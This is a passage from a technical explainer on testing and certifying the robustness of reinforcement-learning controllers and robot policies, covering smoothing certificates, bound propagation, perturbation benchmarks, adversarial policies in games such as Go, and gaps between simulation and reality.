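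The hopper test had a much larger budget. If all eleven readings are off by 0.075 for 1,000 steps, B is 7.9. A guarantee of 74 per cent success would require σ to be 7.9 as well, about eight times the normal spread of the readings. The policy would then have to succeed 95 per cent of the time with so much noise that a robot could hardly balance.

More noise strengthens the guarantee only if the policy still succeeds often enough. Suppose that raising σ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the undisturbed success rate from 95 to 80 per cent. With a perturbation budget of B = 0.5, the guaranteed success rate rises from 20 to 34 per cent, but with B = 0.1 it falls from 87 to 72 per cent. The tester therefore has to know the budget before choosing the noise level.

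The guarantee covers the policy with noise added, not the original policy, so the noise must stay on in operation. Kumar and colleagues also added noise during training. A tester can still add noise to a frozen policy that was trained without it and apply the formula, but p may be low.

### From success to average reward

A tester can certify an average reward by applying the formula to many success conditions. In CartPole, the simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent earns one point for each step it survives, up to 200, so its average score is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step. If these were 99 per cent for each of the first 100 steps and 90 per cent for each of the rest, the average would be 189. With B equal to σ, the formula guarantees probabilities of at least 91 and 61 per cent, and therefore an average of at least about 152.

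Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting on CartPole, Mountain Car (driving a weak car up a hill), and shortened versions of Pong and Freeway. For CartPole and one round of Pong, the smoothed policies' guaranteed averages were higher than the measured averages of ordinary policies under attack. This shows the certificates can be useful, though the smoothed and ordinary policies were trained differently.

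Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed policies, which lost much less reward than the certificates allowed. This may be because the bound is loose for these tasks or because the attack was weak, and they do not claim to know which.

The certificate became useless in a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 points. The formula uses only the final score, the noise and the budget, so it allows for a game in which one early perturbation ruins everything that follows. In Pong, a lost point has little effect on the next rally, so an adversary would have to attack repeatedly, but the formula does not account for this.

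### CROP and ReCePS

Both of these later methods use smoothing, but they certify different things. *CROP* offers a certificate for each decision and several for the reward. For a decision, it averages each action's Q-value over Gaussian noise and places the averages on a scale from 0, the lowest possible value, to 1, the highest. If the best action is at q₁ and the second best at q₂, the choice cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 length of up to

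r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

If values can range from 0 to 10, the two best actions average 8 and 5, and σ is 0.2, then the radius r is 0.084. Widening the range to 0 to 20 with the same averages would halve r to 0.042. The range of a trained network's outputs is unknown, so the method estimates it from a large set of valid states and clips any outputs that fall outside the estimate.

CROP can bound the total reward either by smoothing whole episodes, as Kumar and colleagues do, or by searching through the possible paths of an episode. At each state, the search finds every action that a permitted perturbation could cause, follows each one, and keeps the lowest total reward. This can give a tight bound, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps make about a million paths to search.

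Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, certify the average reward of an episode directly. They treat an attack as a change in the probabilities of whole episodes, limit the size of that change, and use an optimisation program to find the lowest average reward possible within the limit. They solve an equivalent form of the problem with only two unknowns, using 1,000 noisy episodes, and use another 10,000 to calculate a bound at 99 per cent confidence.

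| | CROP | ReCePS |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | Each action, and the total reward | The average total reward |
| Perturbation | Up to ε in L2 at every step | A total budget for the episode, in L2 or L1, or a number of changed actions |
| Access to the network | Q-values for the certificates on single actions | None beyond running the policy |
| Tests | Nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, a highway task and CartPole | CartPole, Mountain Car and Freeway, among others |

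Mu and colleagues certify a policy against changed actions by making it choose an action other than its best one with a set probability. This randomness serves the same purpose as noise in the observations.

They report higher guaranteed rewards than Kumar and colleagues for L2 budgets, most clearly on Freeway, though this advantage shrinks as the noise grows. Their program took 0.016 seconds per budget on CartPole, compared with 0.039 for Kumar and colleagues' method, and both took about 0.03 on Freeway. These times exclude running the episodes, which takes far longer.

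The theory behind this advantage may not be stronger. The worst-case game of Kumar and colleagues also applies to average rewards, if the reward falls steadily as the noise in the first number rises. The average reward under attack then equals their bound exactly, so no valid method that uses only the sampled rewards can guarantee more, even with unlimited samples. Any real gain must therefore come from how the two methods allow for sampling error.

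The choice of formula can matter a great deal. Here are three bounds for the same case, with a success probability of 95 per cent, σ = 0.2 and a total budget of 0.2:

| Calculation | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | 74% |
| Largest possible change in any probability (total variation, used in ReCePS for L1) | 57% |
| Steepest possible change in the smoothed average (used in CROP for whole episodes) | 15% |

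The last figure fits Mu and colleagues' finding that CROP's bound for whole episodes was much weaker than those of the other two methods. It applies only to that part of CROP, and CROP also includes the tighter search. The 57 per cent guarantee is also lower than it needs to be. Any perturbation with an L1 length of at most 0.2 also has an L2 length of at most 0.2, so with Gaussian noise the tester can use the first formula and guarantee 74 per cent.

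### Including the dynamics

Smoothing treats the environment as a black box, so its guarantees must hold for the worst possible environment. In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) instead learn a model of the environment. They pass ranges of states through the policy and the model in turn, so that the ranges contain every state an adversary could cause.

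They illustrate this with a system that starts at s = 1. Its policy repeats its observation as its action a, its reward is s + a, and its next state is s + a plus random noise with an average of zero. Each observation can be off by 0.5. Leaving out the noise, the calculation for two steps is:

1. The first observation is between 0.5 and 1.5, and so is the action. The reward is between 1.5 and 2.5.
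2. The next state is also between 1.5 and 2.5, so the second observation and action are between 1 and 3. The second reward is between 2.5 and 5.5.
3. The total is between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without perturbation.

The guaranteed reward is therefore 4. In this case an adversary can actually reach it, by reporting both states 0.5 too low.

Ranges can also be far too wide. Controller B's next position is 1.2x + u, where u is minus its reading. If x is within w of the target, u is between −(w + 0.1) and w + 0.1. If a program bounds x and u separately, it can only place the next position within 2.2w + 0.1 of the target. Starting on target, this gives bounds of 0.1, then 0.32, which is past the failure limit of 0.2. But u cancels most of x, so the machine never passes 0.125. Feedback control relies on this link between position and command, so the program must preserve it to prove that B is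 safe, as the straight lines did in the car example.

Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by training the policy and calculating the bounds together. Their training algorithm rewards policies whose guaranteed return stays close to their ordinary return. On the hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, their policies had much higher guaranteed returns than policies from two other robust training methods, and similar returns under actual attacks. The approach works with continuous torques, which the action-by-action methods cannot handle directly.

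Its guarantee depends on the learned model. Yang and colleagues assume that the model's prediction is off by more than a set amount with probability at most δ_E at each step. They widen the range of states by that amount and prove, with confidence 1 − δ, that

true return under attack ≥ R̂ − √( Var/(δN) ) − ( 1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ ) · C

R̂ is the average guaranteed return over N simulated episodes, Var is the variance of those returns, T is the number of steps, and C is a constant. Simulating more episodes reduces the second term but not the third. If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps (δ_E = 0.001), the factor before C is 0.095 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000, so the model can be too inaccurate to certify a full hopper episode.

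The assumption about the model must also hold for every state and action. Developers can measure the model's error on data from their own runs, but an adversary tries to push the robot into states those runs seldom reached. A tester should check the model's predictions in such states before relying on the certificate.

### Certificates in 2026

An average reward can hide rare disasters, so Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the method of Mu and colleagues to a score that penalises variation. For a total reward X and a negative number β, the score is

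(1/β) · ln E[ exp(βX) ]

which is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A policy that always earns 1 has a score of 1. With β = −1, a policy that earns 0 half the time and 2 otherwise scores 0.57, although its average is also 1.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of β and certified them on CartPole, Lunar Lander and a problem of deciding when to replace a machine. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the guaranteed score, particularly for large perturbations, but too much lowered it again because the policies became overcautious. The same pattern appeared even when they certified the ordinary average score, so developers can tune β for the certificate they need.

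Their derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first state. Taken literally, this assumption would exclude most of the attacks in earlier tests. The proof by Kumar and colleagues fills this gap for L1 and L2 budgets by showing that the guarantee is worst when the attack is on the first observation. Li and colleagues also give the correct total variation formula, 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where ε is the budget. The version in Mu and colleagues has a misplaced bracket and would give 0.32 instead of 0 for a perturbation of zero.

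*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from a tolerated loss, as Chen and colleagues do, and finds the largest acceptable change in the sensor's behaviour. It analyses finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states. In one version of the problem, the adversary cannot change a perturbation after choosing it, as with the held errors in random tests.

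The size of system that a certificate can handle depends on the method. Bound propagation is limited by the size of the network and the width of the ranges. Smoothing has no such limit, and Kumar and colleagues certified policies that take 84-by-84-pixel images. Their certificate for full Pong failed with images of the same size because the game was longer. The 2026 experiments on CartPole and Lunar Lander use only four and eight readings, so they extend what a certificate can measure more than the size of the systems it covers.

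A tester can check whether smoothing is feasible before running anything. Smoothing guarantees success more than half the time only if B/σ is below Φ⁻¹(p), which is 1.645 for p = 0.95. A perturbation of 0.05 per step over 1,000 steps gives B = 0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.58, so σ must be at least 0.96. If the readings are normalised, that noise is about as large as their ordinary variation, so the tester needs a shorter episode, a smaller bound or a proof that includes the dynamics.

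## What a passed test leaves unshown

Suppose a controller passes every kind of test described so far. No search finds a damaging perturbation, thousands of random episodes stay within the failure limit, and a certificate covers every false reading within ε. These results cover only one kind of change, up to a set size, around one set of reference data, and usually in one simulator. Experiments that vary these conditions give some idea of how well the results hold under others.

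### Other kinds of change

A robot that tolerates errors in its readings may still fall on a slippery floor. *RobustRLlib* broadly tests whether robustness carries over to changes like this. Chen and colleagues compared 20 training algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, and trained each with five seeds. They froze the policies and tested them in 220 settings across walking, object handling, navigation and driving, with 20 episodes per setting. Half of the settings were for policies trained online and half for those trained offline. Nearly all the settings changed the physics, such as gravity, motor strength or friction, and none changed the observations. For the hopper, the mildest of four levels of change set a quantity to 0.9 or 1.1 times its normal value, and the most severe set it to 0.6 or 1.4 times.

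The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the six standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe, on a scale where a random policy usually scores 0 and a strong reference policy 100. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. Eight of the 14 robust methods were designed for changed physics, so the comparison partly tests them on the problem they were designed to handle. One of them, DR-SAC, varies the physics during training. For the walking robots, the variation was between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal, which is exactly the range of the mildest level.

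Part of the lead comes from the ordinary algorithms on which the robust methods build. *RobustRLlib* therefore also compares each robust method with its own base algorithm, where it has one:

| Robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Lead over all standard methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with a changed training objective | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Online, with varied physics in training | 6.6 | 9.6 |
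| Offline, with a changed training objective | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Offline, with altered training data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, with a learned model of the physics | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The offline methods with a learned model lead the standard methods by 9.8 points, but their gain over their own base algorithm is only 2.5 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The online gains may be somewhat overstated, because ATLA-PPO and a variant of it trained for about five million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for two million.

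A second experiment on the hopper tested false readings, altered actions, changed physics and delays separately. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under both changed physics and delays, while ATLA-SA-PPO, an ATLA variant built to resist false readings, did best under both false readings and altered actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of change. What a method was built to resist is therefore a reasonable guide to whether to try it first, but it doesn't reliably predict what the trained policy will withstand.

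*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers a wider variety of changes, with 22 that are in place from the start of an episode and 20 that happen during it. It tests 17 policies that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Their undisturbed success rates ranged from 64 to 98 per cent, and the changes during an episode lowered success by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Many such policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so these results are indirect evidence about the controllers discussed here, although a tester can perturb both in the same way.

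Success under one kind of change did little to predict success under another. When the instruction was reworded before the task began, every policy still succeeded in at least 46 per cent of trials. When the timing of control changed, for example through a fixed delay, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5 per cent of trials or fewer. Results also depended on when the change occurred. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 57 per cent of trials if the container for the object moved before the task began, but in 29 per cent if it moved during the task. With a displaced camera, its success rate was 6 per cent if the change came before the task and 61 per cent if it came during the task.

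The same benchmark includes two closely related policies, one of which had trained on perturbed scenes from an earlier robustness benchmark. That policy averaged 59.2 per cent under changes made before the start, and the other averaged 59.3. The extra training may have helped with the changes it contained, but in this comparison it did not visibly help with a new set.

Testers can add more kinds of change, and for delays, friction and motor strength this takes little extra work. But they have to think of each kind, and a list of 42 still leaves out many. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't vary mass, friction or stiffness.

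### Several changes at once

Testing a controller under one change at a time doesn't show how it will perform when several occur together, such as a worn motor, a dirty lens and a wet floor. If it works in 90 per cent of cases under each of two changes alone, it could work in anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of cases under both. The two changes may cause failures in the same cases or in different ones, and each may worsen or offset the effect of the other.

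Sawada and Kasahara designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They used six changes: camera position, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image quality, the accuracy of movement, and the wording of the instruction. For each of 400 fixed combinations of task and starting state, they ran six policies under each change alone and then under all six together, with the same values as before. They repeated this at three severities. Two outcomes are of particular interest:

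- In an *emergent failure*, the policy succeeds under each of the six changes alone and fails when they occur together.
- In a *compensated success*, it fails under at least one change alone and succeeds when they occur together.

Emergent failures and compensated successes can cancel out in an average. At medium severity, the policy OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.5 per cent of cases and compensated successes in 13.75 per cent. Its success rate under all six changes together was therefore almost the same as the share of cases in which it succeeded under each change separately, although the two results differed in more than a quarter of cases. At mild severity, the policy VLA-JEPA failed in 13 per cent of the combined cases. Three-quarters of these failures were emergent, so testing the same cases one change at a time would have missed them.

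Some of these switches may be due to luck. Suppose a policy succeeds at random in 95 per cent of runs, whatever the changes. It then succeeds in all six single runs in only 74 per cent of cases, and the combined run gives a different result from the single runs in 29 per cent. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the experiment for the three policies that act partly at random, the rates of both outcomes moved by less than three points, but luck would also produce stable rates.

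Other results are better evidence that the changes interact. OpenVLA-OFT is not among the policies that act at random. Luck of the kind in the example also produces far more compensated successes than emergent failures, about 25 per cent against 4, whereas VLA-JEPA at medium severity had 22.75 per cent emergent failures and 11.75 per cent compensated successes.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports larger interactions. To judge them, a tester can calculate how many cases should survive if two changes do not interact. If a policy succeeds at rates p₁ and p₂ under two changes alone, then even if the two sets of failures never overlap,

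success under both ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

A measured rate well below this limit means the combination makes the policy fail in cases where neither change alone would. The table applies the formula to π0.5, one of the stronger policies.

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Lowest rate without interaction | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size, tabletop texture | 81% | 94% | 75% | 81% |
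| Container moves, robot suffers a setback | 77% | 65% | 42% | 23% |
| Robot suffers a setback, instruction is reworded | 65% | 94% | 60% | 18% |
| Fit between object and container, object colour | 70% | 93% | 63% | 13% |

The first pair shows no sign of an interaction. The last shows a very large one, but a tester should check it before blaming the policies. Five very different policies all scored between 9 and 13 per cent on this pair, and one of the benchmark's eight test tasks is 12.5 per cent of the total. The policies would score about this much if each completed one task and failed the other seven, perhaps because those seven had become impossible. Reviewers checked 1,648 altered tasks over six rounds, but that number covers only tasks with a single change. If any controller completed the combined tasks, that would show they are possible.

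*RobustRLlib* tested the strongest online and offline robust methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, under combined disturbances. For the hopper, these were changed friction, mass and motor strength, along with pushes, inaccurate torques and delayed commands. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. This is weaker evidence of interactions between the disturbances than it seems, because the delay alone reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds and the changed physics alone reduced it by even more. The result does show that these methods lose much of their performance when several plausible faults occur together.

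Nobody can test every combination of changes. The 42 changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three. A tester who already has the single-change results can add one run per case with all the changes together, as Sawada and Kasahara recommend. With six changes, this adds a sixth to the work. It reveals whether combinations cause trouble, but not which changes are responsible. To find those, the tester can start with changes that share a cause, such as cold weather, which may stiffen joints and make the floor slippery.

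### Image changes outside the bound

A certificate for small pixel errors does not cover every change that looks small to a person, because some of these changes are large by the measure used in the test. Shifting a black-and-white image sideways by one pixel changes the pixels along every vertical edge from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most people would not notice the shift, but its L∞ size is 1, a thousand times the perturbation of 0.001 that defeated the Atari policies in 2017.

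In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) made ordinary changes to the images that Atari policies receive, including blurring, compression, shifts, slight rotation, and changes of brightness, contrast and perspective. These changes do not depend on the policy, so they require neither its weights nor a search for the worst pattern. She used a measure of how similar two images look to people to keep the changes hard to notice. The altered images substantially reduced the policies' scores.

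Korkmaz also compared ordinary policies with policies trained to resist small pixel errors, and found the ordinary ones more robust to changes such as shifts and rotations. A tester who chose between them by testing small pixel errors could therefore have chosen the worse policy for a real camera. One possible explanation is that training against pixel errors teaches a policy to rely on broad patterns in the image, which a shift or rotation moves.

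This reversal does not apply to robust training in general. In *RobustRLlib*, the robust methods led the standard ones at every level of severity. But most of its tasks give the policy a list of numbers instead of an image, and many of its methods do not train against observation errors. The two results are compatible if robustness to small pixel errors is a poor substitute for robustness to camera movements, much as a policy's tolerance of blur is weak evidence of its tolerance of brightness changes. The tester should therefore test these image changes separately for a controller that uses a camera.

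### Accurate readings of an unfamiliar situation

A controller can also fail when all its readings are correct. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots that compete in pairs. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. They froze the policy of a runner that had learned by playing against other trained agents, then used PPO to train a new blocker against it. The new blocker could only move its own body, and could not alter the runner's readings or the physics.

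The trained blocker collapsed into odd postures on the ground instead of learning to block, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86 per cent of games after less than 3 per cent of the training steps that the runner had needed. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games.

In a further experiment, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then won 99 per cent of games against the odd blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. Accurate information about the blocker's unfamiliar posture had therefore been disrupting its running. A local test around ordinary games would probably not have revealed this, because the postures are far from any in those games.

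The robot arms in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* showed a similar effect. In one test, an obstacle appears on the route while the arm carries an object, but another path remains free. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9 per cent of trials when it kept receiving new images, and in 50 per cent when the benchmark temporarily froze its view just before the obstacle appeared. For π0.5, the figures were 21 and 41 per cent. Four of the five policies in this experiment did better with the frozen image.

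#### Attacks on Go programs

A Go program can have such weaknesses even if it plays better than any human and looks many moves ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The adversary does not play Go well, but it won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy is to lead KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

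The positions are legal and KataGo receives them without error. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, so the weakness is not specific to one network. Human experts learned the strategy and won with it unaided.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training a defender against new adversaries, and replacing the usual network with a different type. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the effective new attacks were variations on the ring.

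These experiments are strong evidence against inferring general reliability from excellent average play. They are less relevant to a controller that has no opponent, such as one that runs a heating system, than to a machine that shares a space with people, who can behave in ways that no training run included, whether on purpose or not. Testers can use the same method in a simulation by having a search program control the pedestrians or other vehicles, limited to movements that they could really make.

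#### When behaviour should change

Most local tests check that a controller behaves the same way after a small change, so passing them does not show that it will react to a change that matters. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes successful policies that still reached for an object after it had been removed, and that moved in almost the same way when meaningless words replaced the instruction. These are examples, not measured rates. A policy that ignores its instruction will pass every test that only rewords the instruction. A simple check is to include a few changes that should alter the behaviour, such as a different target object, alongside each set of changes that should not.

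### States far from all reference data

The perturbation sets around a list of reference states cover very little of the space of possible readings. Fifty full episodes of the hopper give 50,000 states. With a bound of 0.075, each perturbation set is a box 0.15 wide in each of eleven dimensions. If the readings range over two standard deviations on either side of the mean, one box fills (0.15/4)¹¹ of that space, and all 50,000 together fill at most about one part in 100 billion.

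This figure exaggerates the problem, since the hopper cannot reach most combinations of its readings. In a closed-loop test, the robot also moves through states that were not on the list, but only those that the chosen starting points and perturbations lead to. A stronger push or a different start may take it to a state it never reached in testing.

A more useful measure of coverage compares the reference data with operating records that were not used to choose that data. For each recorded state, the tester finds the distance to the nearest reference state, using the same scaled measure as in the test. If 4 per cent of the recorded states lie farther away than ε, the local evidence does not apply to those states, and the tester can check whether they have something in common, such as season or load. New test cases should start from these states.

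Engineers can also have the program measure the distance during operation and switch to a simpler controller when the current state is too far from the reference data. The policy is then used only within the limits of the test. The simpler controller must be able to recover from the states in which it takes over, so it needs its own tests starting from those states. The distance must also be calculated from readings chosen so that a sensor fault would not make an abnormal state look normal.

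### Errors that the simulator and the test share

Many of the tests described so far ran in the same simulator used for training. If that simulator leaves something out, the policy never learns to handle it and the test never checks for it. More episodes, a stronger search or a tighter certificate cannot expose the omission, because they all rely on the same simulator.

Controller B in the earlier example comes with a proof that sensor errors of up to 0.1 cannot move the machine more than 0.125 from its target. Suppose that the real machine carries out each command one step late, a delay that neither the simulator nor the proof includes. The machine starts on target, with no command waiting, and its sensor always reads 0.1 too low. Its positions after the first three steps are 0, 0.10 and 0.22, so it passes the failure limit of 0.2 on the third step. The proof is correct for the equation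 x′ = 1.2x + u, but the real machine does not follow it because of the delay.

Measurements from real hardware can narrow this gap. *RobustRLlib* used delay and command noise measured on a real robot to help set its test levels. But its scores came from simulation, so they do not show whether a policy fails in simulation when it fails on the robot. Testing that requires running the same policies in both settings.

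Xuanlin Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and real tests of robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They built simulated versions of real set-ups and carefully matched the images and the way the arms respond to commands. Success rates in simulation correlated strongly with those on the real robots, and the simulation also reflected how sensitive the policies were to several kinds of change. This is encouraging for tests that compare policies, at least when the simulator is matched to the robot this carefully.

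A correlation between simulated and real failure rates is weaker support for an acceptance limit. If three policies fail in 1, 2 and 3 per cent of simulated trials and in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of real ones, the correlation is perfect, but a limit of 5 per cent applied in simulation would accept all three even though each exceeds it in reality. To check the limit, the tester needs real trials of the candidate, including some at the perturbations it handled worst in simulation. Thirty real trials without a failure give a 95 per cent upper limit of only 9.5 per cent on the failure rate. A test of that size can still reveal a large error in the simulator, especially if the real robot fails where the simulated one never did.

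Running the policy in a second simulator is a cheaper check. If the policy passes in one simulator and fails in the other with the same settings, at least one simulator is inaccurate in a way that affects the policy's performance. Agreement is less informative, because both simulators may use the same simplified contact model or omit the same delay.

### The case for local tests

These gaps limit what a pass shows, but they do not make the test less useful when a controller fails. A single reproducible failure within the bound refutes the claim that the controller is robust there, provided the perturbation could really occur and the task was still possible. If the acceptance rule permits some failures, as with random noise, one failure may not justify rejecting the controller, but it still gives the engineer a case to replay.

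Small errors are present in every situation the controller will face. A heating controller may never encounter a once-in-a-century storm, but its thermometer will be slightly wrong every day. A controller that fails under ordinary sensor error is unsuitable for use even if it handles storms well, so it makes sense to test it with small errors first and stop there if it fails.

Local tests take much less effort than broader ones. Sawada and Kasahara needed 10,400 runs for each policy. Reviewers of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* checked 19,776 recorded runs, more than 82 hours of video, to make sure the altered tasks were valid. A small error in a sensor reading rarely makes a task invalid, so a program can generate and run thousands of such cases without anyone needing to check them.

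Developers can also reuse the same cases for every new version of a controller, and need fresh cases only for the final decision. If version 12 passes a case and version 13 fails it with the same random numbers, the developer knows that the update changed something and can look for the cause. A broad test that draws new scenes each time doesn't allow this case-by-case comparison.

Changing one thing at a time also helps locate a weakness. In Sawada and Kasahara's experiments, the policy UniVLA succeeded in 3.8 per cent of cases under the most severe camera changes and 88.8 per cent under the most severe lighting changes. An engineer with these two figures knows to work on how the policy handles camera changes. A single score for all six changes would have shown only that the policy did badly.

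Knowing the weakness can help researchers repair it. In an experiment reported in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 received extra training with ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, covering five kinds of change. On tasks outside that training, its average success under those kinds of change rose from 48 to 70 per cent. Success rose from 20 to 96 per cent with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8 to 21 per cent with a displaced camera. Because the training included these kinds of change, the gains do not show that the policy became robust in general.

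Broader tests also depend on choices. The average lead of the robust methods in *RobustRLlib* would be different with other tasks, other levels or another mix of changes. *RobustRLlib* weights its tasks equally, which is convenient for comparing algorithms, but no machine spends equal time hopping, driving and opening doors. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests eight tasks, and another eight might change the ranking. Nobody can sample from everything that might happen, because no such list exists. A local test has the advantage that its limits are easy to state. The reader can see which data, changes and ε it used, and can judge whether the intended use stays within them.
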